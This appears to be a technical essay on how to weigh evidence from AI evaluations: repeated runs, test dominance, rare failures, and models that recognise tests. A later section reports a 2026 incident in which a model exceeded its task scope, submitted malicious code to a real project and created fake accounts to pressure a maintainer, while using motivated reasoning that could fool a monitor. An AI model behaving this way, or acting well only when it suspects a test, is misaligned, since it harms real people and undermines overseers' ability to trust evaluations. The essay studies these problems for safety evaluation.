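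The failure after the first batch shows that training a model takes more evidence about the reward than classifying text as toxic or harmless. More data of the same kind fixed the failure, so it was not due to ambiguity in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Bou and colleagues also found that updating in batches produced a much narrower distribution than updating in a single round, with similar accuracy. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result however one divides a fixed dataset, so some of the narrowing may come from their approximations. A narrow distribution also rules out only the rival reward functions that the reward model can express, which here were weighted sums of fixed text features.

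The negative results carry over to language models better than the positive ones, because tests cannot separate goals with identical rows, whether or not the model has a reward function. The positive results show that behaviour is enough for some uses, but they depend on the model being optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising with respect to some stable reward, which nobody has shown for a large language model. Evaluators can still apply the tolerance condition to an ordinary list of goal hypotheses by grouping the goals their tests cannot separate and checking whether, within each group, the same decision is best for every goal.

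The theorem on changed environments matters less for a chatbot than for an agent that uses tools. When a model writes text, each word it chooses is added to the end, in both testing and deployment. That step involves no chance, so redistribution can change only the rewards of impossible steps. An agent that sends emails, runs code or buys things gets responses it doesn't control, and a simulated server or customer may respond with different probabilities from a real one. Evaluators would then have the same problem as with the permitted action, and they could reduce it by varying how the simulated servers and customers respond.

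## Repeating tests and deciding when to stop

Evaluators can usually run a test more than once, so they must decide when to stop. How much evidence they need is a separate question from whether a report keeps what matters for the decision. A complete transcript of one run may be too little evidence to act on, while a count of alarms over a thousand runs may be more than enough, even though it omits much of the detail. To decide whether to continue, evaluators can compare the expected value of further testing with its cost.

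### The value of another run

The value of further testing is the expected payoff of testing more and then choosing the best action, minus the expected payoff of choosing now. If some plan for further tests is worth more than it costs, the current evidence is not yet enough.

Suppose evaluators in the constructed example repeat the alarm test, which reports only "quiet" or "alarm", and the results are independent given the AI's goal. Each quiet result multiplies the odds of state 0 by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each alarm divides them by 7. The odds start at 1 to 2. After two quiet results they are 9 to 2, so the probability of state 0 is 9/11, or about 0.82. An alarm in a third run would bring the odds to 9 to 14, a probability of about 0.39. That is still above the cutoff of 1/3, so the third run has no value because the developer would deploy after either result.

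Two more runs could change the decision, because two alarms would lower the probability of state 0 to about 8% and the developer would then restrict the system. Two alarms have about a 10% chance of occurring, and the average gain over all results is 0.8/11, or about 0.073. Evaluators can get the same gain with fewer runs on average by running the fourth test only if the third ends in an alarm. This plan takes 1.21 runs on average, so it is worthwhile if a run costs less than about 0.06. Evaluators who considered only the next run would stop after two quiet results.

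If every run costs the same, the best rule in this example is to continue while the probability of state 0 lies between two limits and to act once it leaves that range. Cheaper runs widen the range. If the payoff for deploying a harmful system is changed to −10, the cutoff for deployment rises to 11/13 (about 0.85), and two quiet results no longer reach it. Three would, so the third run, which was worth nothing under the earlier payoffs, is now worth 0.87.

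Evaluators who have to fix the number of runs in advance can calculate the value of each number. For the deploy-or-restrict decision with the original payoffs, the values are:

| Runs of the alarm test (constructed example) | Value | Gain from the last run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | |
| 1 | 1.067 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 1.147 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 1.171 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 1.243 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 1.259 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 1.276 | 0.017 |

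The gain from each additional run does not fall steadily. If each run uses resources worth 0.04, the third run adds less than it uses, but the third and fourth together add 0.096 and use only 0.08. Evaluators should therefore compare whole plans rather than stop at the first run that adds less than it uses.

### How repetition changes a comparison

Repeating two tests can reverse their ranking for a decision. One run of Liu's test P is worthless for the deploy-or-restrict decision, and one run of test Q is worth slightly more. With two runs of each, P is ahead:

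| Value for deploy-or-restrict | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| Two runs | 0.787 | 0.733 |
| Three runs | 0.847 | 0.736 |

A single result of P is no evidence of harm, because the two harmful goals make opposite results more likely. Two runs of P give the same result half the time under the intended goal and 68% of the time under either harmful goal. If the results match, the probability of the intended goal (state 0) is about 27%, and the developer restricts the system. If they differ, it is about 44%, and the developer deploys the system.

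A summary that loses nothing in one run can also lose something when the test is repeated. With equal priors, the alarm summary loses nothing for the deploy-or-restrict decision for up to four runs, but with five it loses about 0.003 on average. Suppose that three of the five runs are quiet and two end in an alarm. Someone who knows only this restricts the system. But if the full record shows that the alarms were one b and one c, the probability of state 0 is 36%, so deploying is better. Each harmful goal tends to produce the same kind of conduct repeatedly, so a mixed pair of alarms is weaker evidence of harm than a matching pair. Evaluators who plan to repeat a test should therefore check the summary of the whole series, not just the summary of one run.

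A ranking that holds for every decision cannot reverse in either of these ways. Blackwell proved in 1951 that if one test dominates another, n independent runs of the first dominate n independent runs of the second. Someone with results from the first test can imitate the second by applying the processing rule to each result separately. An ordinary sufficient summary also stays sufficient over repeated runs.

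### Dominance that appears only after several runs

Blackwell then asked whether the converse holds. It does not, because two runs of one test can dominate two runs of another even when a single run of the first does not dominate a single run of the second. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, credit early examples to Stein and Torgersen and discuss a later one by Azrieli.

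One case of Azrieli's example compares a two-state version of the revealing test, which identifies the goal half the time and otherwise gives a blank result, with an accurate test, which always names a goal and is right 90% of the time. Neither test dominates the other in a single run. If the goals are equally likely and the payoff is 1 for naming the right goal and 0 otherwise, the expected payoff is 0.9 with the accurate test and 0.75 with the revealing test. But when the revealing test identifies a goal, it is always correct, so its user can be certain of the goal after any result that isn't blank. This makes it better for a decision where one mistake is disastrous.

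After n runs, the chance that the revealing test has given only blanks is 1/2ⁿ. Someone who is imitating the accurate test has to report some series of results even then, without knowing the goal. They can succeed only if 1/2ⁿ is no larger than the overlap of the accurate test's two rows, which is the sum, over all possible series of results, of the smaller of the series' two probabilities. The comparison goes back and forth before it settles:

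| Runs of each test | Chance of only blanks | Overlap of the accurate test's rows | Does the revealing test dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.2000 | No |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.0171 | No |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 0.0171 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.0055 | No |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.0055 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 | No |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | Yes |

With ten or more runs, the revealing test dominates the accurate test. Comparing single runs by mutual information would have favoured the accurate test, which provides 0.53 bits when the goals are equally likely, compared with 0.50 for the revealing test.

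Mu and colleagues work out which two-state tests eventually dominate which others. Their condition uses the Rényi divergences of a test F, a family of measures of how well F distinguishes state i from state j:

R_t(i, j) = 1/(t − 1) × log Σₓ F(x|i)ᵗ F(x|j)¹⁻ᵗ, for t > 0

The formula is undefined at t = 1, where its limit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Larger values of t give more weight to results that strongly favour state i. The theorem assumes that no result of either test rules out a state, and that the strongest evidence one run can provide for each state differs between the tests. Under these assumptions, one test dominates the other in all sufficiently large samples exactly when its Rényi divergences are higher for every t and in both directions. The theorem still holds if the better test can rule out a state, as the revealing test does.

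The condition is necessary because each Rényi divergence increases with the value of the test in some particular decision, so a dominant test must have higher divergences. Rényi divergences also add up over independent runs, so n runs have n times the divergence of one, and repetition never changes which test has the higher divergence. To show that the condition is sufficient, Mu and colleagues examine the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is a sum of independent terms, one per run. The Rényi divergences determine how quickly the probability of a misleading sum shrinks.

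Rényi divergences also show how many runs of one test can replace a run of another. In large samples, the smallest ratio of one test's Rényi divergences to another's is the number of runs of the second test that each run of the first can replace. By this measure, each run of the revealing test can replace at least 1.36 runs of the accurate one, whatever the decision.

### Liu's counterexample for three goals

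Audits usually involve more than two candidate goals. For this case, Mu and colleagues found a similar set of necessary conditions and conjectured that they are also sufficient. In place of two rows, the conditions compare products of powers of all the rows:

Σₓ Πₛ F(x|s)^α(s), where the exponents α(s) add up to 1

Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix majorization in large samples*, proved a slightly weaker version of the conjecture. Their theorem requires strict inequalities for all the relevant exponents and for certain limits as the exponents grow, where only the most extreme result counts. The conjecture allows ties in some of those limits. Haapasalo (2026), in *Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments*, extended the theorem to tests with continuous results, such as suspicion scores.

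Farooq and colleagues did not know whether any pair of tests is covered by the conjecture but not by their theorem. Liu's P and Q are such a pair. P satisfies all of Mu and colleagues' conditions for being better than Q, but Liu proves that P does not dominate Q at any number of runs, so the conjecture is false.

The proof treats each result as a point in a plane. Its coordinates are the result's probabilities in states 1 and 2, each divided by its probability in state 0. P's results are at (0.4, 1.6) and (1.6, 0.4), and the product of the coordinates is 0.64 for both. Each coordinate of a series of runs is the product of the corresponding coordinates of its results, so every series of n results from P lies on the curve where the product of the two coordinates is 0.64ⁿ. Result 2 of Q is at (1.2, 0.533), which also has a product of 0.64, so a series of n such results lies on the same curve.

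If n runs of Q were a garbling of n runs of P, Q's point for this series would be a weighted average of P's points. The curve is strictly convex, so any average of two or more different points on it lies strictly above it. Since Q's point is on the curve, it would have to coincide with one of P's points. But the ratio of the first coordinate to the second is (9/4)ⁿ for Q's point and a power of 4 for each of P's points. These ratios can't be equal, because (9/4)ⁿ has a factor of 3 in its numerator and no power of 4 does.

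The counterexample depends on an exact tie. For both tests, the largest value of F(x|0)/√(F(x|1)F(x|2)) over the possible results is 1.25. If Q's operators randomly replaced its result with a coin toss once in a million runs, the tie would break in P's favour, and by Farooq and colleagues' theorem, P would dominate the noisier Q in large enough samples. Liu's result settles the conjecture, but evaluators who estimate their tables from data can never establish an exact tie.

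Liu also describes families of tests for which the conjecture holds. In one family, each state is a list of yes-or-no traits, and each trait has its own independent test. An audit might fit if it tested separately for power-seeking and resistance to retraining, and neither trait affected the test for the other.

### How many runs one decision needs

Dominance requires a single number of runs that is enough for every decision. A developer with one decision can ask for less. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, let the required number depend on the decision, and almost any two tests can then be ranked. They measure how well a test distinguishes two states with an efficiency index:

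ρ = min over t between 0 and 1 of Σₓ F(x|i)ᵗ F(x|j)¹⁻ᵗ

The index is 1 if the two rows are identical, and lower values are better. As the number of runs n grows, the gap between the value of the test and the value of certainty shrinks roughly in proportion to ρⁿ. With more than two states, the rate depends on the hardest pair to distinguish among those that call for different actions.

For the deploy-or-restrict decision, the hardest pair of states has an index of about 0.949 with P and 0.995 with Q, so in the long run Q needs about ten runs to match one run of P. P's index is also lower for every other pair, so P eventually does better in any decision with finitely many actions and a single best action for each goal. This is consistent with Liu's theorem because, although some decision favours Q at every number of runs, it is not always the same decision. Both tests also come closer to revealing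 the goal as runs accumulate, so if payoffs stay within a fixed range, Q's largest possible advantage approaches zero.

Moscarini and Smith state that if neither of two tests dominates the other, then neither dominates after any number of runs of each. The revealing test and the accurate test are a counterexample, but Moscarini and Smith's ranking of tests for a fixed decision doesn't depend on this claim.

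They also calculate how many runs to buy. At low prices, the number is roughly the logarithm of the price of a run divided by the logarithm of the test's index, ρ. The alarm test has an index of about 0.783 for distinguishing the intended goal from either harmful one, so cutting the price to a tenth justifies only about nine more runs. Raising all the payoffs tenfold has the same effect, so a developer whose stakes are a thousand times higher needs only about 28 more runs. When runs are cheap, developers should buy fewer runs of a better test, because its index is lower.

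Under Moscarini and Smith's precise formula, the gain from each further run eventually falls steadily, but the formula doesn't cover tests with only two results. The alarm test is one of these, so its gains in the table can go up and down. The exponential rate, which Torgersen had already established, also applies to two-result tests.

The slow growth in the number of runs is encouraging, but it depends on a harmful goal producing an alarm fairly often and on the runs being independent.

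### Rare failures

A harmful goal may be visible in only a tiny share of situations. If a system fails with probability q in each run, the chance that n independent runs produce no failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. When no failure occurs in n runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the largest q for which this chance is at least 5%. This bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

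A thousand clean runs therefore leave an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, a system that handles a million tasks would fail about 3,000 times. To bring the bound down to one in a million, evaluators would need about three million clean runs. If they start with a uniform prior on the failure rate and see n clean runs, the probability of at least one failure in the next n tasks is still about one half.

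The evidence about goals is just as weak. In a constructed case, a system with the intended goal never fails, and one with a harmful goal fails once in 10,000 runs. A thousand clean runs raise the probability of the intended goal only from 33.3% to 35.6%. About 11,000 clean runs would shift the odds as much as one quiet result of the alarm test.

Evaluators can learn more by recording more than whether each run failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that almost always gets a safe answer may still have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful one. A single sampled answer is a garbling of this probability, so knowing the probability is at least as informative for any decision as seeing the answer.

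Their method extrapolates from the queries with the highest probabilities of failure. Q(n) is the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds, and they assume that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, which extreme value theory gives some reason to expect. In a constructed example, the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failure, but would have good reason to expect one at a larger scale.

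Jones and colleagues tried this on two of Anthropic's 2024 models and their base models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest ones, underestimated it 72% of the time.

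These forecasts are consistent with the 3/n limit, which assumes nothing about the pattern of risk across queries. They go beyond it by assuming that the pattern among the riskiest test queries extends to still riskier ones, and that test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment. The fit uses only the ten highest probabilities, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the test set. If a harmful goal depends on a trigger absent from all the test queries, it may have no effect on those ten probabilities.

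Evaluators may also want to see what a rare failure looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that draw examples of a behaviour from a model, in proportion to how likely the model is to produce them. It measures how many model calls a method needs, how realistic its examples are and how well they cover the different forms of the behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline. The baseline samples from the model until it has collected some real examples, then trains a copy of the model on them. If the behaviour occurs with probability q, each example takes about 1/q samples on average, so the baseline needs the most samples for the behaviours that are hardest to find by ordinary testing.

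### When runs are not independent

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent once the goal is fixed. Runs that share a scenario, a prompt template or a grader often are not, and they then provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

Suppose that in the constructed example the second run of the alarm test merely repeats the first result half the time and is otherwise independent. Two quiet results then have probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 in state 0 and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 in either harmful state. They multiply the odds of state 0 by about 4.4 instead of 9, so its probability is 0.69 instead of 0.82. An alarm in a third, independent run would lower that probability to 0.24, which is below the cutoff, so the third run is worth 0.08. An evaluator who wrongly treated the first two runs as independent would calculate that the third was worth nothing and stop.

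In the extreme case, every run gives the same result as the first. For example, 30% of systems with a harmful goal might never misbehave in scenarios of this kind while the other 70% always do, and 10% of systems with the intended goal might always set off the alarm while the other 90% never do. The table for a single run is unchanged, but the probability of state 0 after a thousand quiet results is 0.6, the same as after one.

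By a standard formula, m runs of one scenario, with correlation r between each pair, estimate a failure rate as precisely as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent runs. With 20 scenarios, 50 runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, the thousand runs are equivalent to about 64 independent ones. If the runs within each scenario always agree, they are equivalent to only 20. In that case, if no run fails, the upper bound is about 14%, compared with 0.3% for a thousand independent runs, and it applies to the share of scenarios in which the system would fail. Evaluators with a fixed budget should therefore usually add scenarios before they add repetitions.

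### Goals that produce the same signals

Repeated runs can't distinguish goals with identical rows in the probability table, because the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. The two harmful goals have identical rows in the alarm summary, so with unlimited runs a developer learns for certain whether the goal is harmful but nothing about which harmful goal it is. This information is worth 4/3 for both the deploy-or-restrict decision and the repair decision. Knowing the exact goal would also be worth 4/3 for deploy-or-restrict, but it would be worth 2 for repair. A single run with the full record is worth 7/5 for repair, which is more than any number of runs with the alarm summary.

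Repeating a test works slowly when its rows differ only slightly. If the alarm rate is 10% for one goal and 11% for another, evaluators need about 1,800 runs to distinguish them as well as one run of the alarm test distinguishes the intended goal from a harmful one. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. Evaluators are then likely to learn more from a test in which the two goals lead to clearly different behaviour. If a system recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, it gives the same signals as one with the intended goal, so more tests that it recognises will not expose it.

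## When the AI responds to being tested or the error rates are unknown

Blackwell's theorem compares fixed probability tables, and the evaluators in the constructed example have so far known theirs exactly. But an AI system, unlike a blood sample, may act differently when it judges that it is being tested. In the extreme case, it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. When a system reacts to being tested, the probabilities in the table depend on that reaction as well as on the system's goal, so evaluators who measured them under other conditions will have the wrong numbers.

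### How recognising a test changes the table

Suppose, in the constructed example, that a system in state 2 recognises the alarm test and behaves in it as a system with the intended goal would. Its alarm rate then falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Suppose instead that a system with any of the three goals recognises half of its tests and never sets off an alarm in those.

| State (constructed example) | Alarm rate, original | Only state 2 responds | All states respond alike |
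|---|---|---|---|
| 0: intended goal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1: harmful goal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 2: other harmful goal | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

When only an AI in state 2 responds to being tested, the best rule is still to deploy after a quiet result and restrict after an alarm. With equal priors, one run is worth (0.9 × 2 + 0.7 + 0.1)/3 = 13/15, or about 0.87. An evaluator using the original table makes the same choices but expects 16/15. After a quiet result, they put the probability of the intended goal at 60%, but it is 3/7, or about 43%. The probability of state 2 also rises to 3/7, because a quiet result is now as likely in that state as in state 0.

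This change is not a garbling, because states 1 and 2 have the same row in the original table but different rows in the new one, and no processing rule that ignores the state could separate them. The system can separate them because its response depends on its own goal, which no clerk or grader knows. Blackwell's theorem therefore doesn't rank the new test below the original, and the new test is better for telling the two harmful goals apart. If a developer already knows that the goal is harmful, and the two harmful goals are equally likely, the original alarm gives no information about which one the system has. With the new alarm, a developer who knows the new table can identify the goal correctly 80% of the time.

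When the system responds to testing in the same way in every state, the change is a garbling that turns half of the alarms into quiet results. One run is worth 13/15 here too, but repeating the test has different effects in the two cases. Alarm rates of 5% and 35% still differ, so evaluators can learn from unlimited independent runs whether the goal is harmful, and the value rises to 4/3, the same as with certainty. If the system responds only in state 2, states 0 and 2 have identical rows, and evaluators can learn from unlimited runs only whether the system is in state 1. The developer restricts it in state 1 and deploys it in the other two, for a value of (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.

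So far the wrong table has only made the evaluator too optimistic, but it leads to a bad decision if deploying a harmful system has a payoff of −10. By the original table, three quiet results out of three make the intended goal 93% likely, so the evaluator deploys after seeing them and expects this plan to have an average payoff of 0.95. The correct probability is 49%, and the plan's average payoff is −1.62. Restricting the system without testing it would have averaged 0.67. More runs don't correct the mistake, because after ten quiet results the evaluator is almost certain of the intended goal, while the correct probability is still one half.

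Evaluators benefit a little if the system doesn't recognise every test. If a system in state 2 fails to recognise one test in ten, its alarm rate is 16%, and with enough runs evaluators can again tell it from a system with the intended goal. But they need about 60 runs to do this as well as one run of the original test did, and they need to know to look for a rate of 16%.

### What has to come from outside the tests

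In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked what evaluators must assume before they can rely on each kind of evaluation. He separated capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try.

In the simplest kind of test, evaluators give a model some inputs and observe what it does. Hubinger argued that this is trustworthy only if the model isn't gaming the evaluation, since no training step penalises it for any answer it gives. He also expected capable models to be better at spotting tests than evaluators are at disguising them. Some evidence that a situation is real is easier to check than to fake, and a cautious model could treat every situation as a test until it saw such evidence.

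Training the model on the task before testing it makes deliberate underperformance harder. If the training uses reinforcement learning, evaluators must assume that the model doesn't avoid successful attempts that training would reward. If it uses fixed examples drawn from the same source as the test, they must assume that the model can't manipulate its own training, which Hubinger thought would stay very difficult for models until they were well beyond human-level capability. Both methods measure what a model can do after training, so they are of little use for finding out what it would do by default. To find that out, he proposed evaluating how well developers understand a model's internal workings, but wrote that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably.

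The constructed example shows how much evaluators must establish by other means. Let p₀ be the prior probability of the intended goal, and c the prior probability of any goal under which the system would behave identically in every available test. Each test result multiplies both by the same factor, so however many tests the system passes, the probability of the intended goal can't rise above

p₀ / (p₀ + c)

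With p₀ = 1/3 and a payoff of −10 for deploying a harmful system, deployment requires a probability of at least 11/13, which is possible only if c is at most 2/33, or about 6%. Behaviour in the tests can't lower c relative to p₀, so the reasons for thinking c is small have to come from elsewhere, such as how developers trained the system or what they find inside it. Hubinger made the same point when he wrote that confidence in behavioural tests must rest on something unrelated to those tests.

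His argument is about clean results, and bad results keep most of their weight as evidence. When the AI responds to testing only in state 2, an alarm still lowers the probability of the intended goal from 1/3 to 1/9. In 2023 Hubinger thought capability evaluations were enough for the time being, because most models then couldn't have caused a catastrophe even if they had tried. That reason was bound to stop applying as models improved.

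### Testing as a move in a game

Game theory offers a partial reply to Hubinger. If the system or its builder anticipates the test, evaluators can treat the test as one of several tools, alongside penalties, commitments and repeated dealings, and ask how much easier it makes getting a good outcome. A test that reveals nothing about goals can still be worth running because it can deter sabotage. If a system would gain 1 from sabotage but lose 5 if caught, a known inspection rate above 20% makes sabotage a loss on average. This deterrence works only if the system knows about the inspections and expects the evaluators to act on what they find. Someone who wants to learn the system's goal would prefer it not to know about them, so one test can rarely do well at both deterring sabotage and revealing the goal.

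Many tests of people are cooperative. A job candidate, for example, helps the interviewer judge their work. A system with the intended goal might likewise take more care when it notices a test, which would help evaluators recognise its goal. If such care lowered its alarm rate from 10% to zero in the constructed example, and the harmful systems stayed at 70%, one run of the alarm test would be worth 17/15 instead of 16/15. If a system in state 2 could copy the extra care perfectly, the run would be worth only 0.9. Cooperation is therefore most useful in tasks where a harmful system could copy the good behaviour only by giving up something it wants.

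Prediction from tests may also get harder as systems improve, because a more capable system can adjust its behavior to more features of its situation. A test predicts behavior in deployment only if it matches deployment in every feature the system responds to.

The strategic player may be the company that built the model. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a game in which an evaluator announces how it will score models and a developer then chooses which model to build. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks that covers only part of what matters to society, the developer has no incentive to do well on the rest. They prove that the evaluator can do better by keeping its list private and scoring the model on one task drawn at random. The developer's best response is then to do well on everything it thinks the evaluator might ask. The loss to society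 is at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

where μ describes how much each task matters, π is the developer's belief about which tasks will come up, TV is the total variation distance, and B is the largest difference in score between any two models on any task.

A score based on one task is very noisy, but each extra task the evaluator uses reveals more of the task list to the developer. With k tasks per round, the variance of the score is roughly proportional to 1/k. Under favourable assumptions about the developer's initial beliefs, Truong and colleagues bound the loss after t rounds of a fixed test by 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of possible tasks. The loss can never exceed B, so this bound is useful only while the developer has seen fewer than N/3 tasks. With 100 possible tasks and ten per round, that is three rounds, after which the evaluator has to keep finding new tasks.

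These results are about which capabilities a developer builds, and they apply only partly to a model's goals. Keeping test scenarios private stops a developer from training a model to pass them, but the model could still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a cybersecurity challenge in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake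 accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and AISI as accepting that its own test design choices had partly enabled it.

During that run Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it took them for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. The investigators replayed the run from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. Models on long tasks work from a summary of their earlier progress, and the investigators added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information which stated or suggested that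 the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. They then either let the model carry on, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

The edits changed what Mythos 5 said about attacking but not whether it attacked. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. Of the seven models, only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

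The investigators listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model, and every one of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task. This is a problem for monitoring, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept a justification it finds there.

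In a second experiment, investigators ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, each with an outside party that the model had no permission to attack. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to that party and, when it stopped before doing so, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
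|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
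| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they therefore cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

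### Which goals the attack rates leave open

For Mythos 5, the replay counts against the most innocent hypothesis, that it avoids harming real people and had made an honest mistake about who was real. If that were true, the attacks should have become rarer as the evidence mounted. The replay doesn't quite rule this out, since a model could have read the added information as part of the exercise. Nothing in the results suggests that Mythos 5 wanted to harm the maintainer for its own sake, and an explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. The results best fit a system that pursues its assigned task and gives too little weight to people who are in the way. That is a harmful goal in the sense used here, because it predicts harm in deployment whenever a task has a harmful shortcut.

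For the newer Anthropic models, at least two hypotheses predict almost no attacks in the 100 scenarios. The first is that the model respects the limits of its task wherever it is. The second is that it respects them when it suspects an alignment test and otherwise behaves more like Mythos 5. These hypotheses correspond to states 0 and 2 when only state 2 responds to testing.

The second hypothesis is hard to believe on its own. If Mythos 5.1 attacked 60% of the time when it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test, it would have to be suspicious in 99.5% of runs to reach a rate of 0.3%. It is easier to believe that better training lowered the underlying rate and suspicion lowered it further. Counting the runs in which a model voices suspicion doesn't show how much each contributed, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. When the investigators asked Mythos 5 afterwards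 what its task had been for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time.

The replay also shows that a rate from one set of scenarios may not hold in another. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attacked in the 100 scenarios, but both often attacked when they took over Mythos 5's run just before the attack. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is particularly weak evidence of good intentions because it stopped mostly due to practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same goal might have got past them.

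Evaluators could fill in more of the table if they knew how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that this figure is missing for Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to find how often a model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of which way those choices changed or by how much. A model that becomes slightly more polite in tests and one that refrains from sabotage only in tests could both score 43%.

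In the other direction, GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated.

### Choosing a plan when the table is uncertain

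Evaluators who can't settle on one table may still be able to list the possible ones. Economists call a test ambiguous when the decision maker knows only a set of tables that contains the true one. A cautious evaluator can judge each plan by its expected payoff under the worst table in the set.

Suppose the alarm rate in state 2 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.7. With the original payoffs, deploying after a quiet result and restricting after an alarm guarantees 13/15, more than the 2/3 available without a test. If deploying a harmful system instead has a payoff of −10, no number of runs guarantees more than 2/3, because in the worst case, the alarm rate is the same in states 0 and 2. This evaluator gains nothing from the alarm test and needs a different kind of evidence.

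Blackwell's idea of imitation still works for ambiguous tests. One test is at least as good as another in the worst case if a single processing rule turns every possible table of the first into a possible table of the second. Evaluators with the first test can apply the rule and then follow any plan designed for the second. Whatever the true table is, their expected payoff equals the plan's payoff under one of the second test's possible tables, so it is at least the plan's worst-case payoff. The same rule has to work for every table because the evaluators don't know which one is true.

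Transcripts are therefore at least as good as the pass rate computed from them, even when the model recognises the test, because its reaction is already in the transcripts when the grader reads them. This comparison assumes that both come from the same run. If a model behaves differently because it knows that somebody will read its transcripts in full, an audit that reads them and an audit that uses only the pass rate are different tests, and neither needs to be a garbling of the other.

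An evaluator who waits for the result before considering the worst case can do worse than one who never runs the test. In a constructed example with two states, the intended goal has a prior of 80%. Deploying pays 1 if the goal is intended and 0 if it is harmful, and restricting always pays 0.5. The test records whether the model remarks that it may be in a test, and the evaluators can't agree on what such a remark means:

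| Possible table (constructed) | Remark, intended goal | Remark, harmful goal | Probability of intended goal after a remark | After no remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful systems remark more | 0.2 | 0.9 | 47% | 97% |
| Intended systems remark more | 0.8 | 0.1 | 97% | 47% |

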